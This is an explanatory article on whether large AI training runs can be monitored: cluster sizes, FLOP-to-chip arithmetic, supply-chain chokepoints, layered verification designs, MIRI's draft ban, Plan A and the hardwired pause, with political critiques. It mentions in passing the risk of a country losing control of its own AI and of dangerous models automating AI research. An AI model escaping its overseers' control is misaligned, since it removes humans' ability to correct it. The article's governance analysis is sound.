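# Whether large AI training runs can be monitored and governed

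## Large training runs and the clusters that carry them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. Its supporters point out that training the most capable models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and draw as much electricity as a town. A government may be able to count machines on that scale, much as arms inspectors have counted missiles and reactors, but it has no good way to count ideas or copies of a program. Experts disagree about whether a government could count the machines well enough to enforce a rule, and much of the disagreement is about how many chips a training run uses, how much power it draws and how long it lasts.

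### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, or that adjusts them further to make an existing model more capable. A program feeds examples through the model, measures the error in each output, changes the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

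Both use compute, a word for computing power in general and also for the total number of calculations in a task. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, a difference like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. Developers paid for this growth because a model's training error falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute rises, though particular skills can appear less predictably.

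Inference with a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands for the run that trained it. But many copies of a popular model run at once, and Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2020 that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning. The same hardware can often do both training and inference, so a hall full of AI chips is not necessarily training anything. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests internet traffic as one clue, because a site that serves customers constantly exchanges data with them, while a site that trains models typically reads data stored on the premises.

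### What a cluster consists of

A cluster is a set of AI chips linked so that they can work on one task. In a large training run, each chip handles part of the model or the data and repeatedly exchanges results with other chips, so slow connections would leave most of them idle. The field's standard chip for comparison is the H100, made by the US company Nvidia. A server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Almost all the electricity becomes heat, so cooling capacity has to grow in step with computing capacity.

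Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite and drone images and a company filing to trace the history of one such site, in Memphis, Tennessee. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Builders began clearing land in February 2025. By September, they had installed a battery facility and 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW) of computing. Gas turbines to power the site were also in place across the state line in Mississippi. The first 110,000 or so processors came online in October. The owner has since added more chillers, more turbines and large arrays of fans. Epoch AI, a research group, could count much of this equipment because it stands outdoors.

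Sites use different chips, so analysts compare their computing capacity in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format, divided by the H100's. The first batch of processors at Colossus 2, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two sites with equal totals may not train a model equally fast.

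### The largest sites in late 2026

The table lists the five largest sites by compute in Epoch AI's data from late November 2026, with one Chinese site for comparison. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 |
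| New Carlisle | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of its site estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates describe sites rather than clusters, and Epoch AI counts buildings within roughly 10 kilometres of each other under one owner or operator as one site, whether or not a network connects them. An owner may also split a site among many users and jobs, so each figure is best read as an upper limit on the size of the cluster that the site could hold.

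The largest known AI data center had a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview reports that its 86 tracked sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, which leaves more than half at sites outside the database.

Horinger has far less computing capacity than the leading American sites. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest site. That estimate fits an earlier figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2; with the late-November figure, the share is nearer 5.5%. China has at least one other large site, Alibaba's Zhangbei, which Epoch AI's data put at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Horinger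 needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.84 at Colossus 2. A builder with less efficient chips needs a larger installation that gives off more heat to reach the same computing capacity, so an outside observer has more to see.

### From FLOP to chips, days and megawatts

Rules about training usually speak in FLOP, while inspectors and satellites deal in chips and power lines. The conversion between them takes a few lines of arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% utilisation is a reasonable working assumption. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs:

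- 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds;
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million H100-days;
- 2.9 million ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW, so 30,000 chips would draw about 30 MW. At the maximum rating of the eight-chip server, they would draw 38 MW before cooling. The same computing capacity would take over 60 MW with hardware that uses as much power for its capacity as Horinger's.

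A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. At the same utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for this run, which is too long for a developer competing with others, and 100,000 would need 29 days. All of Horinger would need about five weeks. Colossus 2 would need two days if it could work as a single cluster, though this is optimistic because utilisation tends to drop as clusters grow. A run that would have occupied the world's largest site for a month in late 2024 would now use a small part of the largest site's annual capacity.

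That drift matters for the choice of a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and draft international agreements propose limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A threshold can refer to the total FLOP of a run or to the FLOP per second that a cluster can deliver. An inspector who knows which chips a cluster contains can calculate its speed immediately, but to calculate the total, the inspector also needs to know what the chips have been doing for months.

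### Four properties of compute

An AI model depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues justify regulating chips by arguing that compute has four properties the other inputs lack or have in weaker form: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large compute clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, and Sastry and colleagues calculate from the server's power rating that it would draw more than 25 MW, excluding cooling. They caution that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that an observer who finds the building still does not know which models it holds.

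Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep it from someone else. A chip is in one place, and while one user occupies it, another cannot. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, and access is hard to restrict. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Export controls on chips can have large effects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the US controls in place, calculates that sales of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

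Chips are also easy to quantify, since they come in discrete units with known specifications. For example, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch AI's work, describes how analysts made the Horinger estimate. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, inferred the electrical power, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody could quantify the talent of Huawei's engineers in a comparable way. However, the estimate measures computing capacity, and what a model can do with a given amount of compute changes as algorithms improve.

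The supply chain offers regulators the most opportunities for oversight. An advanced AI chip has three main components: logic dies, which do the calculating; stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data; and the packaging that joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* data set, and TSMC also controls nearly all capacity for the leading packaging method. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought more than 90% of that packaging capacity and of the memory, by value, in 2025. An inspector at the packaging plants would therefore see most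 of the world's new AI chips and few other products.

Huawei is the main exception. It designs its own Ascend chips, and a register that covered only TSMC's customers could miss Chinese production. That production is small for now and limited by memory supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Of the four properties, concentration is the one that rival governments are spending money to undo. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns more generally that the period in which the industry is concentrated enough for such controls to be practical is getting shorter, while some of the hardware they would need is still years from completion.

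### Three tasks for a monitoring body

Enforcing a threshold that states had agreed on would have three parts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, each with its own test of success.

A monitoring body would have to track every new chip in scope from the factory, through packaging, to a facility that inspectors can watch. This chip tracking depends on the supply chain being narrow. The body would also have to find existing chips that somebody has kept back. Most owners would report their chips when an agreement began, and their clusters would become declared clusters. A hidden cluster is one that its owner has not reported and means to keep unknown. The goal is that no unknown facility exceeds the threshold. Finally, the body would have to check what the known chips do, so that no declared cluster carries out a forbidden training run disguised as something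 else.

Chip tracking and the search for hidden clusters depend on each other. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to find hidden clusters only once, at the start, because no new chips could be diverted to build more. If the search failed, inspectors would be monitoring only the compute that owners disclosed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for hidden data centres, because they argue that such centres may be hard to find and that advances in distributed training, which splits the training of one model across several sites, will let many modest data centres act as one large one.

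For declared clusters, they describe a system of accounting for chip time. The owner keeps a register of what the chips have done, inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the owner then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, on the assumptions above, the unexplained remainder would have to stay well below 2.9 million H100-days. Colossus 2 uses that many every two days, so even a small gap in the register would matter at the largest sites.

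Supporters of monitoring argue that states could police an agreement on large training runs because the runs are easy enough to detect and the chip industry is concentrated enough. Critics reply that monitoring would fail against a determined state or cost too much. Others want a government to build the most powerful AI itself, in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs.

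## The case that large training can be monitored

Supporters of monitoring argue that governments acting together could watch every large cluster, because training a dangerous AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies can make those chips, and thousands of chips at work leave traces that outsiders can find. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), most plans for halting dangerous AI work start from the same premises, and limit access to large numbers of chips or monitor what owners do with them. These premises describe today's industry fairly well, but the conclusion also depends on a forecast that they will stay true for as long as an agreement lasts.

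### Facts and forecasts

Frontier models, the most capable of their day, need many chips to train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats thousands of high-end chips running for several months as the scale worth monitoring, and notes that leading developers were already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the Indian newspaper Mint in 2026 that a run well beyond the scale of OpenAI's Astra model would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

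It is less clear whether danger begins at that scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They also cite evidence that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year.

Chip companies rely on a few specialised suppliers, which makes the supply chain even narrower. ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors in its lithography machines. Each machine is shipped in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the article in Mint. High-purity quartz comes from only a handful of places. A state that wanted a secret source of advanced chips would have to obtain or reproduce many such specialised products and skills at once. It is uncertain how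 long this will remain so difficult, since China is already building up its own industry.

Satellite images give outsiders a check on what the owners of large clusters report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of building sites with company announcements and finds inconsistencies between them. Staff are another possible source of information. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' employees. But all this evidence comes from projects whose owners made little effort to hide them. A hidden cluster might leave less evidence, and fewer people will know about a training run if AI takes over more of the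 engineering.

Complete coverage is the least certain part of the argument. No monitoring body has yet accounted for all the world's AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on known chips cannot rule out a project that does both its research and its training in secret data centres. Four designs published between July 2025 and October 2026 are meant to close that gap or make it less important.

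### Six layers of verification

The most general design comes from Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, an American research institute. It would let states check compliance with almost any rule about the models, data and code in large-scale AI work, but does not itself limit training. For example, a rule might require developers, before releasing a model widely, to test whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

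Owners would first declare which large clusters they have and what those clusters have done, using technology that keeps the details confidential. A monitoring body would then check that:

- each declared task happened as the owner described it;
- the declared tasks comply with the rules;
- the declared clusters carried out no other large tasks;
- nobody has a large hidden cluster.

If all four statements are true, no large violation can have taken place. Small violations of different kinds could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin in the thresholds.

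They then describe six layers, each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, perform all four checks without the other layers.

One layer consists of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features built into or attached to an AI chip that report or limit its use. A chip might run only approved system software and sign a record of each task. This would give the monitoring body its clearest view of what the chip was doing. However, individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

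Two more layers use separate devices that technicians could add to existing chips. A network tap records or fingerprints the data passing through a cluster's cables. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw. They would work alongside recomputation, which means rerunning part of a declared task to check that it gives the declared result. For a narrow margin of error, a monitoring body might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Neither taps nor sensors can find a hidden cluster, so monitoring would also need chip tracking or tamper-proof servers that refuse to run forbidden tasks.

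The other three layers, which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, depend on people. They need little new technology and could start quickly. Intelligence agencies can also work without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. All three layers are less likely to succeed when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal to the violator.

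Baker and colleagues list 15 further methods, including satellite images, financial audits and cameras in data centres. They consider each one too limited, or too easy to evade, to perform any of the four checks on its own. But these methods can still push a violator into taking other risks. For example, an owner who wants to hide a building from satellites may need more contractors, any of whom might report it.

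### Why independent layers help

Suppose a state breaks the rules and each of the six layers has a 50% chance of detecting it. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss the violation is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, so the chance of detection is about 98.4%. With only three layers, it would be 87.5%. A monitoring body could therefore get good results by combining mediocre methods, even though every method on the list has known weaknesses.

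The gain shrinks if the layers fail together. Suppose that in one case out of five the violator has an advantage that defeats every layer. For each layer to still average 50%, its chance of detection must be 62.5% in the other four cases. Six layers then detect the violation with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.375^6), or 79.8%, and three layers with probability 75.8%. Adding more layers cannot raise the probability above 80%.

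Some weaknesses affect more than one layer of the six-layer design. Using a small, carefully vetted team, or automating work to reduce staff, would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. Flaws in supposedly secure hardware could affect both the features inside chips and the devices around them. Locked chips only partly protect against hidden clusters, because somebody first has to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by less technical means.

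Layers can also strengthen one another. Tampering with a chip's design normally involves paper trails and several levels of approval, so an attempt to defeat a technical layer creates potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but nobody has measured how often they would fail together, and any shared weaknesses would reduce the protection they provide.

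Redundancy also has to cover each of the four checks, because a violator can choose the one that is easiest to defeat. If a monitoring body is 98% likely to catch a false declaration but only 50% likely to find a hidden cluster, its chance of catching a careful violator is about 50%.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer has a 5% chance of flagging a compliant state, six independent layers will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the monitoring body respond in stages, first asking for clarification and then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the suspected clusters.

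### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Both countries would sit on an executive council and could check compliance themselves.

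The coalition would first find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity-use data, and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to sites suspected of breaking the agreement). Owners would then have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Chip tracking would bring new chips into the same system. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips and might later rely more on tamper-resistant functions inside them.

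Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are still worth searching for even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. With H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A cluster of 2,000 chips would reach that limit in about two weeks, but 16 chips would need almost five years. The same 16 chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore allows small experiments while making a forbidden run outside the monitored sites very slow.

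These thresholds are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would forbid new runs on the scale of either, though people could keep using existing models. The ban also applies to smaller runs than the six layers would cover, since even 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors enforcing the draft agreement would need to notice smaller violations than Baker and colleagues had in mind, and methods that rely on sampling may struggle to separate them from noise.

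A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval. Some advances come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft agreement therefore restricts research into better general-purpose AI and into anything that would undermine monitoring, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars.

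Monitoring chips cannot reveal researchers' ideas, so the coalition would enforce these restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that the permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. A state that secretly developed a new method would risk exposure if it used the method to train on a monitored cluster.

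The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The coalition would not destroy the chips, so Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could openly leave the agreement and start a large run soon afterwards. They argue that if the coalition dismantled the chips and factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing models.

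### Plan A and the growth of compute

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while the world's compute continues to grow.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, explains how the monitoring would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell chip designers and factories to deliver only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check compliance. They also trace existing chips through customer records, and the project expects them to find 98.5%. Owners then move their chips into licensed data centres, which the scenario calls "whitesites". Each country may send auditors to the other's sites and install monitoring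 equipment there.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models at these sites, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use them for alignment research. The agreement therefore depends on testing what models can do as well as on counting chips. A limit in FLOP would be easier to check but a less accurate guide to how dangerous a model is.

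The contributor favors continuing to advance under supervision, partly because international agreements tend to decay. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university department's hardware may eventually be enough for a dangerous run. A pause with no plan for using the time might leave the world no better prepared than before.

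Plan A relies on compute for much of its progress because states can guard chips more easily than ideas. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors explains that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Governments in the scenario therefore let compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress.

But monitoring gets harder as the stock of chips grows. If inspectors fail to account for 1% of the computing capacity at monitored sites, they miss 100,000 H100-equivalents out of 10 million, slightly more than Huawei's entire Horinger site. Out of 100 million, they miss a million, or about two-thirds of Colossus 2. A larger stock of chips would also speed up a renewed race if the agreement collapsed. The same research agenda mentions a variant that limits compute instead of algorithms, which might be easier to enforce. *AI 2040: Is it Actually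 a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before the two sides resort to threats.

### The hardwired pause

The Berkeley professors belong to a group that proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026, in which states would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead produce chips that run approved models quickly but whose physical design makes them impractical for training new ones. As these inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would retire the older chips that can do both.

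An inference-only chip could have the structure and weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model usually appears within months. The professors argue in Mint that a pause would remove this drawback and make the chips a more attractive investment. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for openly declared research in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

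A law could impose the same division of labour without new chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a stopgap, the US government might require companies to use all their compute for inference. But a company could switch ordinary chips back to training, so inspectors would have to keep watching them. A chip that physically cannot train a new frontier model needs much less supervision. With such chips, the inspectors' hardest task would move from the data centre to the factory, where they would have to confirm that every new chip was a permitted type.

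This advantage comes only after the old chips are gone. Until then, the pause, like the other designs, depends on a good census of existing chips and checks on how they are used. The professors concede that countries might not sustain the pause if the census isn't comprehensive enough. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and they warn that the makers of approved models could become privileged monopolists.

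The plan also assumes that the approved models are safe to run in large numbers. Scher and colleagues argue that once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or can automate much of AI research, governments will have to control inference too. If a hardwired pause began after that point, the chips would have dangerous models built into them.

| Design | What it forbids | Threshold | What it monitors | What continues |
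|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Any large-scale AI work that breaks the rules states have chosen | Thousands of high-end chips for several months | Ownership and use of large clusters, with staff as a source | Smaller projects and all large projects that follow the rules |
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22; at most 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | Existing and new chips, their use, and researchers | Existing models, small runs and specific applications |
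| Plan A | Models above a shared capability ceiling; chips outside the licensed system | A ceiling that both states raise together | Chip factories, deliveries and activity at licensed sites | Commercial training and growth in compute |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | The type of chip, with no limit in FLOP | Chip production, key machines and materials, and older chips | Inference on approved models and declared research in preserves |

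### What nobody has built yet

All four designs depend on equipment or institutions that do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both the features inside chips and the devices outside them until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Few people were working on these problems in early 2025. Computer security usually assumes that a customer can trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, but a monitoring body would have to allow for a government that had enlisted all of them.

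Funding was small too. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of hardware safeguards, and an expected $2–10 million in funding for hardware-enabled mechanisms announced in 2025.

Companies have since begun testing monitoring methods in small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own test of recomputation and network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also reports that another firm, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers at a two-day workshop in Berkeley largely agreed on a first product, which would combine devices that technicians can add to existing data centres with a separate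 checking cluster that lets very little information out. These pilots can show whether the methods work on a rack, but not yet whether they would work across a site like Colossus 2 against a state that wanted them to fail.

The contributor to Plan A estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. But members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* lists these projects among the subjects that need more study. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks on chips are at an early stage, so they want the draft agreement to give inspectors physical access from the start. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

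Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early investment in verification technology could make a later agreement cheaper and ease worries about security. If the technology is not ready when governments want it, they will have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could give one another full visibility into everything their chips do. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off or disconnect them and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors can verify an idle data centre far more easily than a busy one, but its owner would lose the income from inference as well as the ability to train.

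## The case that monitoring would fail or cost too much

Many sceptics accept that large clusters are easier to see than most things governments try to control, but they worry about what would happen next. Much recent criticism concerns Plan A, in which the United States and China let compute grow under joint supervision, because it describes the politics of an agreement in unusual detail. Four of the main objections are about feasibility: states might abandon the agreement, fail to agree on what it forbids, race even faster if it collapses, or find that a new method makes large clusters unnecessary. Another is that even if monitoring worked, governments might abuse it, and lawful users would bear some of the cost.

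### Why a state would keep its word

Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that it cannot give the state a reason to keep obeying as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Fear of a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who gets the profits. Plan A makes research public and gives Chinese companies time to catch up, which might win over Beijing but would be hard for Washington to accept. If the terms preserved America's lead instead, China might see them as a way to hold it back.

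In a simple model, two states each choose whether to hold back or race. Each would most like to race alone and would least like to be the only one holding back. If both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, monitoring can sustain an agreement to hold back, because each state knows that if it starts to race, its rival will notice and do the same. But a state that expects to win a joint race may prefer racing to the agreement. Better information about its rival will not change that preference, and may even strengthen it by showing the state how far ahead it is.

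Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gives the best reply in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A nuclear arsenal rarely threatens the country that owns it, but a country could lose control of its own AI, or its leader could use AI to seize power at home. Each state would therefore have a reason for restraint that does not depend on its rival. That may not be enough. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario points out that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

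The project also expects China to want a deal because it is behind in AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this. It puts the US lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, so China's leaders may not think they need a deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), agrees that terms acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but adds that peace treaties often look impossible until the parties sign them.

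The scenario's authors think political failure is a larger risk than an undetected secret project. In the comments on Mowshowitz's article, one of them estimates a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. Perfect detection would remove the first risk, but it would reduce the second only to the extent that states would otherwise leave because they suspected cheating.

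Friedman also doubts that governments could carry out Plan A. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly but is poorly suited to independent audits. The United States has strong courts and private expertise but struggles to command industry. Plan A requires each country to have both sets of strengths, and roughly 99% of the world's AI compute to be in the system within about three years. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, such as notifications, access to declared civilian clusters and concessions that either side can reverse. These measures would also need some monitoring, so his argument is mainly against a sudden grand bargain.

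### Who decides what is allowed

Governments can agree on what the monitors have found and still disagree about whether to permit it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes an example from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning in 2031. The method would let a model keep learning new skills after its release. American regulators want to ban it because tests before release would no longer show what a model might later be able to do, while Chinese regulators consider it safe. The US president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi accepts a ban that binds both countries.

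The critic objects that the agreement does not determine this result. States usually sign agreements to replace such confrontations with a procedure, as members of the World Trade Organization did for trade disputes. A government would hesitate to give a rival power over its economy without knowing how the two would settle a dispute. A procedure would also be hard to design, because two members have nobody to break a tie and neither is likely to give an outsider the deciding vote.

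One of the scenario's authors replied to the critic that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that case-by-case bargaining with open information is still better than the present situation. He may be right, but that does not show that governments would sign.

Some rules can lead to fewer disputes than others. A reader of the announcement imagines how a ban on an algorithm might work. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new technique. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Months later, the president has to threaten other leaders over a disputed safety score. The reader thinks such bans could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather have governments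 control chips and factories.

A FLOP limit, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, also leaves less room for argument than Plan A's capability ceiling, but states would still need a procedure for deciding when to lower the limit and which research to forbid.

### A pause that makes a later race faster

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that compute would build up under Plan A while the agreement holds back an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems faster and faster. The paper compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

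In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought, a research organisation, works out what this would mean if the agreement collapsed:

- in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5^2 = 25 times faster, so a year of progress would take about two weeks;
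- in 2040, after four, it would be 5^4 = 625 times faster, so a year of progress would take about 14 hours.

Unused methods would also build up as companies published new algorithms and governments forbade the most dangerous. A state that left the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would have enough chips to try them, and each might be tempted to move first for fear that another would.

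These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay points out that extra chips can't shorten some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. If a tenth of the year's work were such waiting, and chips made everything else 625 times faster, the year's progress would still take 37 days, a speed-up of about ten. Even that would leave governments little time to respond.

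How much this matters depends on the danger without an agreement. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's compute. The idea is modelled on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival country.

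If China detected an American violation, it would withhold permission and destroy the American sites. The United States would then destroy China's. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return both countries, without bloodshed, to roughly the compute they had before the agreement. A state that broke the rules would therefore lose the chips that made a fast race possible.

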